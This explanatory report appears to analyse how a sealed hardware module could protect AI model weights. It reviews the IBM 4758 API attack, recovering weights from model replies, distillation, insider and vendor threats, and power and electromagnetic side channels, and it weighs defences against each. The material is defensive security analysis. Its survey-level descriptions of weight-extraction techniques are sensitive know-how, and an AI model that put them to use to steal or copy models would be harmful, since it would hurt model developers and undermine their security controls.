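In November 2001 two University of Cambridge researchers, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, showed how a bank employee could extract secret keys from an IBM 4758 without opening it. The flaws were in the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the banking software that IBM supplied with the card, not in the sealed hardware. The software accepted a series of permitted commands that together revealed a key. Under Premise 5, no permitted operation, and no person with authority over the device, can extract the weights, so a device that protects weights has to rule out similar attacks.

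### One person with the right permission

*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (University of Cambridge, 2001) lists what the attacker needed: about 20 minutes of uninterrupted access to the card, one employee's permission to combine parts of keys, a $995 off-the-shelf circuit board, and about two days of computing. (3DES was a standard cipher in banking.) The attacker could then obtain any key the software protected, which in a bank could include the one used to calculate customers' PINs. In *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond report collecting everything they needed from the card in one ten-minute session.

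The CCA should have prevented an insider from doing this alone. Banks divided important keys among several officers, which was already the standard defence against dishonest staff. But a single officer could still change the key, and the software didn't guard against this well enough. IBM's fix, released in February 2002, separated the jobs of entering a key and checking it. Clayton and Bond confirm that their attack no longer works, and Arnold (2002), writing from IBM on a security mailing list, said nobody had reported a real attack using the method.

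IBM argued that the attack was infeasible in realistic systems, because a well-run bank wouldn't let an insider run any program and copy out the results. It added that the card's hardware certification was unaffected. The University of Cambridge researchers agreed about the hardware, but complained that IBM's marketing of the certificate hid that nobody had validated the banking software. IBM's defence also depended on the bank's procedures, which a sealed device is supposed to make less important. Clayton and Bond thought those procedures were weak on this point, since banks kept poor records of the commands that staff sent to the card, partly because its output was encrypted and looked harmless.

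In *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (2001), Bond and Anderson drew the general lesson that valid commands in an unexpected order can break a device's security policy, so checking each command separately isn't enough. A year earlier, Anderson had asked how a designer could be sure that no chain of 17 commands would leak a key. If a device accepts 100 commands, there are 10³⁴ such chains, before counting the inputs each command can take.

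New commands can also make a previously safe interface insecure. *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) reports that two recent additions to the same banking software exposed keys and PINs again. Anderson and colleagues describe a bank that ordered a special command for a one-off change to its account numbers. The designers warned that the command was dangerous and that the bank should remove it afterwards. The bank forgot, and about a year later a programmer noticed that he could use the command to work out customers' PINs.

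### Why inference is harder to analyse

Researchers have studied the command interfaces of HSMs since the late 1980s. Gekker and colleagues credit decades of cryptographic research with making HSM operations "provably safe", and say no equivalent body of work exists for AI inference. This is generous to HSMs, since Anderson and colleagues reported in 2005 that most cryptographic processors had been found to have at least one interface flaw. Proofs usually cover a single operation, such as signing a message, while the flaws tend to come from combining operations.

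Still, an inference device can't keep its secret as completely as a signing device can. Designers can require that signatures give no practical help to someone trying to find the key, and modern signature schemes come close to this ideal. But a language model's replies are useful because they convey what the model has learned, which is stored in the weights. The designer of an inference device therefore has to decide how much information to let out, without an agreed way to measure it.

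The secure weight module (SWM) would at least accept very few commands, so there would be fewer combinations to check. Most of the difficulty would be in the one command it must accept, which gets a reply from the model.

### Recovering weights from replies

A model's replies can reveal a lot about it. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted AI models, describes a tool that identifies which of 42 model versions an application uses, with over 95 percent accuracy after eight exchanges. Recovering a model's weights is much harder than identifying the model, but researchers have recovered some weights too.

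A language model's final layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for each token the model could produce next. If the list has 10,000 numbers and there are 100,000 possible tokens, all the scores depend on the same 10,000 numbers, so they can vary in only 10,000 independent ways. *From Models to Services* reports that outsiders can use this limit to infer the length of the list, called the hidden dimension, and to notice when the developer has updated the model.

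In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered an entire final layer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as exact and notes that it required no training. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) puts the cost at less than $20. In the example above, the final layer would contain a billion weights, or 0.1 percent of a trillion-parameter model. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major providers have since removed the query options that made this attack possible.

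The rest of the model is much harder to recover. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier method needed around 100 queries per parameter, even for simple networks. If that rate held for a trillion-parameter model, which nobody has shown, the attacker would need 100 trillion queries, or about three years at a million queries a second. None of these papers reports anyone recovering a complete large language model from its replies.

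### Training an imitation

Distillation doesn't require the original model's weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of watermarking for language models, describes how an imitator sends prompts to a hosted model, collects the replies and fine-tunes another model on them. The imitator might want to sell a cheaper competing service or avoid paying for the original.

Brown and colleagues say that models made this way typically perform much worse than the originals. But they cite studies from 2023 and 2024, which are weak evidence about today's models. Companies consider the threat serious. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* cites a 2025 Reuters report that someone may have used OpenAI's outputs to build a competing product.

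Premise 5 still holds under distillation, but the owner may lose much of what the device was meant to protect. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses of AI, and think it must be solved before an SWM can provide its full benefit.

Any customer can attempt distillation, but a developer can limit how many queries each account sends to the developer's own service. A customer that hosts the model can run the device continuously unless the hardware enforces a limit. A device that produced 10,000 tokens a second would generate 315 billion tokens of potential training data in a year.

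Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets their SL5 draft protects, because an adversary could use them for distillation. They propose allowing no connection to outside networks. This could suit a company that uses its best model only for its own research, but not one that sells access to it.

### Limiting what replies reveal

Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the detail in the outputs, adding calibrated noise and monitoring queries for signs of extraction. They expect this to require specialists in hardware security, machine learning and privacy, and perhaps changes to the models.

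Less detailed outputs make the weights much harder to extract. One token chosen from 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a full set of scores for all 100,000 tokens, at 16 bits each, can carry 1.6 million. A terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits, so an attacker who needed every bit would have to collect at least five million full sets of scores, or about 480 billion tokens if the model returned only text. A real attack would need far more, because most of a reply reveals nothing new about the weights.

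Hiding the scores protects much less against distillation, because an imitator can train on the text alone. The device could also withhold the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which is probably especially useful to an imitator. But users would then be unable to check that reasoning.

Adding a little noise to the scores can hide the regularities that extraction depends on, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* proposes this as a defence against finding the hidden dimension. But noise has a similar drawback, because enough of it to ruin the replies as training data would probably ruin them for honest customers too.

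Monitoring works best when the developer can see all the queries and close suspicious accounts, but an imitator can spread queries over many accounts. An imitator who hosts the device also controls its network connection, so the device has to count queries itself and stop at a fixed limit, even if it can't reach the developer.

### People with authority over the device

Between 1967 and 1985, John Walker's family spy ring sold US Navy keys and cipher machine designs to the Soviet Union. Anderson and colleagues write that this convinced the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, that its cipher machines should resist dishonest insiders as far as possible.

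An AI company has employees with comparable authority, who could steal the weights without going near the hardware. Someone who can release the key to the weights can send it to a machine they control. Someone who can sign firmware can approve a version that copies the weights out, and the device will accept it as a genuine update. An employee who maintains the list of software that passes attestation could add a program that leaks the weights.

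Split control means that no single employee can do these things alone. The simplest way to split a key makes every part necessary, so losing one part means losing the key. A threshold scheme avoids this problem. To let any two of five people recover a key, a computer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives each person a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, and therefore the key. One point on its own reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. (Real schemes do the same calculation with whole numbers in a fixed range.)

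The key parts should be combined inside an HSM, because the administrator of an ordinary computer can copy the finished key. The equipment used to load keys into devices also needs protection. Anderson and colleagues mention a pay-TV operator that used PC software to prepare its smartcards. The software became public after someone bought one of the PCs second-hand and recovered the deleted files.

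The device can accept only firmware signed by two people who keep separate keys. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize sensitive operations on weights or on the keys that protect them, and at least one must have the highest internal clearance. They want this enforced technically, for example through split keys, rather than by a written rule. The NIST guidance they build on also recommends rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

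A rough calculation shows how much it can help if no one can steal the weights alone. Suppose 20 people have authority over the weights, the most RAND would allow to make copies at SL3, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being willing to steal them. If one person can act alone, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of the 20 is willing. If theft takes two people, the chance that at least two are willing is 1.7 percent, and if it takes three, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. A state that deliberately recruits or threatens several of them would have much better odds, because each person's willingness would no longer be independent of the others'.

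The second person also has to understand what they are approving. A reviewer can easily check that a colleague is loading the right key, but one harmful change in a large firmware update is hard to spot. Requiring a second signature adds very little security if the reviewer signs everything they receive.

If the weights are frozen, the device could follow a stricter rule and erase them before every firmware update, so that a malicious update would have no weights to copy. The IBM 4758 similarly let an application's developer choose to have the application's secrets erased when the layers below it changed. The model developer could inspect the new firmware before deciding whether to reload the weights, but would still have to trust whoever makes that decision.

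### The chip vendor

The AI company can divide authority among its own staff, but it still depends on the chip's vendor. The vendor typically installs or certifies the identity key that lets the device prove it is genuine, and signs the device's firmware. Security engineers call this the root of trust because every later check relies on it. A vendor employee with access to the signing keys could make a fake device look genuine or approve firmware that leaks weights, and a government could order the vendor to do either.

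Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor manages a TEE's keys by default, and that SWMs may need a different arrangement. The device could require signatures from both the vendor and the AI company on every update, so that neither could change the firmware alone. The AI company could also load its own key into each device after delivery and refuse to send weights to any device without it. A stolen vendor key would then not be enough to pass off a fake device as genuine.

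These measures don't help if the circuits themselves have been tampered with. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all its other protections. They ask chipmakers to guard against tampering from the design stage onwards, and mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme as a possible source for some components. Private companies can use the programme only when working for the government.

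Using two suppliers, the rule that Thiergart and colleagues set for network encryption, wouldn't work as well for accelerators. If a model is split in half between two accelerators, each has its half in plaintext, so one dishonest vendor could still take half the weights.

### Power and radio signals

A sealed device still draws power and gives off electromagnetic radiation, and both vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. An attacker can record these signals many times, average out some of the noise and test guesses about a secret value. Security researchers call such unintended signals side channels and have long used them to attack encryption hardware and, more recently, neural networks.

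The published results are still limited. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes recovering a single weight from a few hundred power recordings. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues measured the radiation from two GPUs, one at close range and one from a distance. Spielman and colleagues took over the software around an Intel SGX enclave and watched which parts of memory the model used, which required no measuring equipment.

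| Study | Hardware | Model | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for edge devices | Two-layer image network | Weights recovered with a probe near the exposed chip |
| Horvath and colleagues, at a distance | RTX 4090, a consumer GPU | Language model with one billion parameters | Signs of individual weights from up to a metre away, through glass |
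| Spielman and colleagues | Intel processor with SGX | Small network with 11 inputs | All first-layer weights and some deeper ones |

In the experiment at a distance, Horvath and colleagues assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and looked for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. From a metre away, they needed two million recordings to rank the right value near the top. They say that exploiting this leakage is not yet practical and that extracting a full model remains difficult even at close range. For a language model, they estimate that each weight could take up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, or about 18 trillion. A trillion-parameter model could then take about 10²⁵ guesses.

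None of these experiments used a data-centre GPU. The Jetson had eight working processor blocks, while an H100 has 132, and each additional active block adds noise. The Jetson's silicon is also exposed, whereas a cooling plate normally covers a data-centre GPU. Horvath and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's inputs, but a technician at a busy inference service can't read customers' encrypted requests. A customer that hosts the device knows its own inputs and could record signals for years while the weights stayed the same, so that customer is again the most worrying attacker.

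A model is easier to steal if its developer made it by adding a small set of new weights to a freely available model, because a thief can download the original model and needs to recover only the additions. This matters for many companies that customize open models, but much less for a developer that trains its own model from scratch.

For a thief who has already copied the encrypted file, the 32-byte key is a more realistic target than the weights. Researchers have often extracted keys through side channels, sometimes from a distance.

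HSM makers have had time to develop defences. Anderson and colleagues point out that a full-size HSM has room for large capacitors that smooth out the signals on its external connections. A GPU that draws 1,200 watts would need much larger capacitors. Metal shielding should stop the leakage that Horvath and colleagues measured at a distance, but it won't stop someone who can put a probe inside the shield.

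Designers can also hide the values inside the chip. Masking splits each secret number into random pieces and processes them separately, so that the signals from any one piece reveal nothing about the original. If a weight is the sum of two random pieces, the chip can multiply each piece by the input and add the results. This gives the right answer but doubles the multiplications and the weight data the chip must read, a much larger overhead than the 10 percent performance loss that Gekker and colleagues would accept for an SWM. The chip can also shuffle the order of its calculations. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, warns that side channels could reveal weights even when the chip computes on encrypted data. She says the right cryptographic methods can stop some physical attacks but require considerable extra computation.

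Spielman and colleagues found that common machine-learning libraries contain functions whose memory use depends on the data, a pattern that cryptographic programmers have learned to avoid. Intel leaves it to developers to remove such patterns from code that runs in SGX. Developers can start removing them now. They can also mask the circuits that handle the key, where masking adds little work, long before it is practical to mask a whole model.
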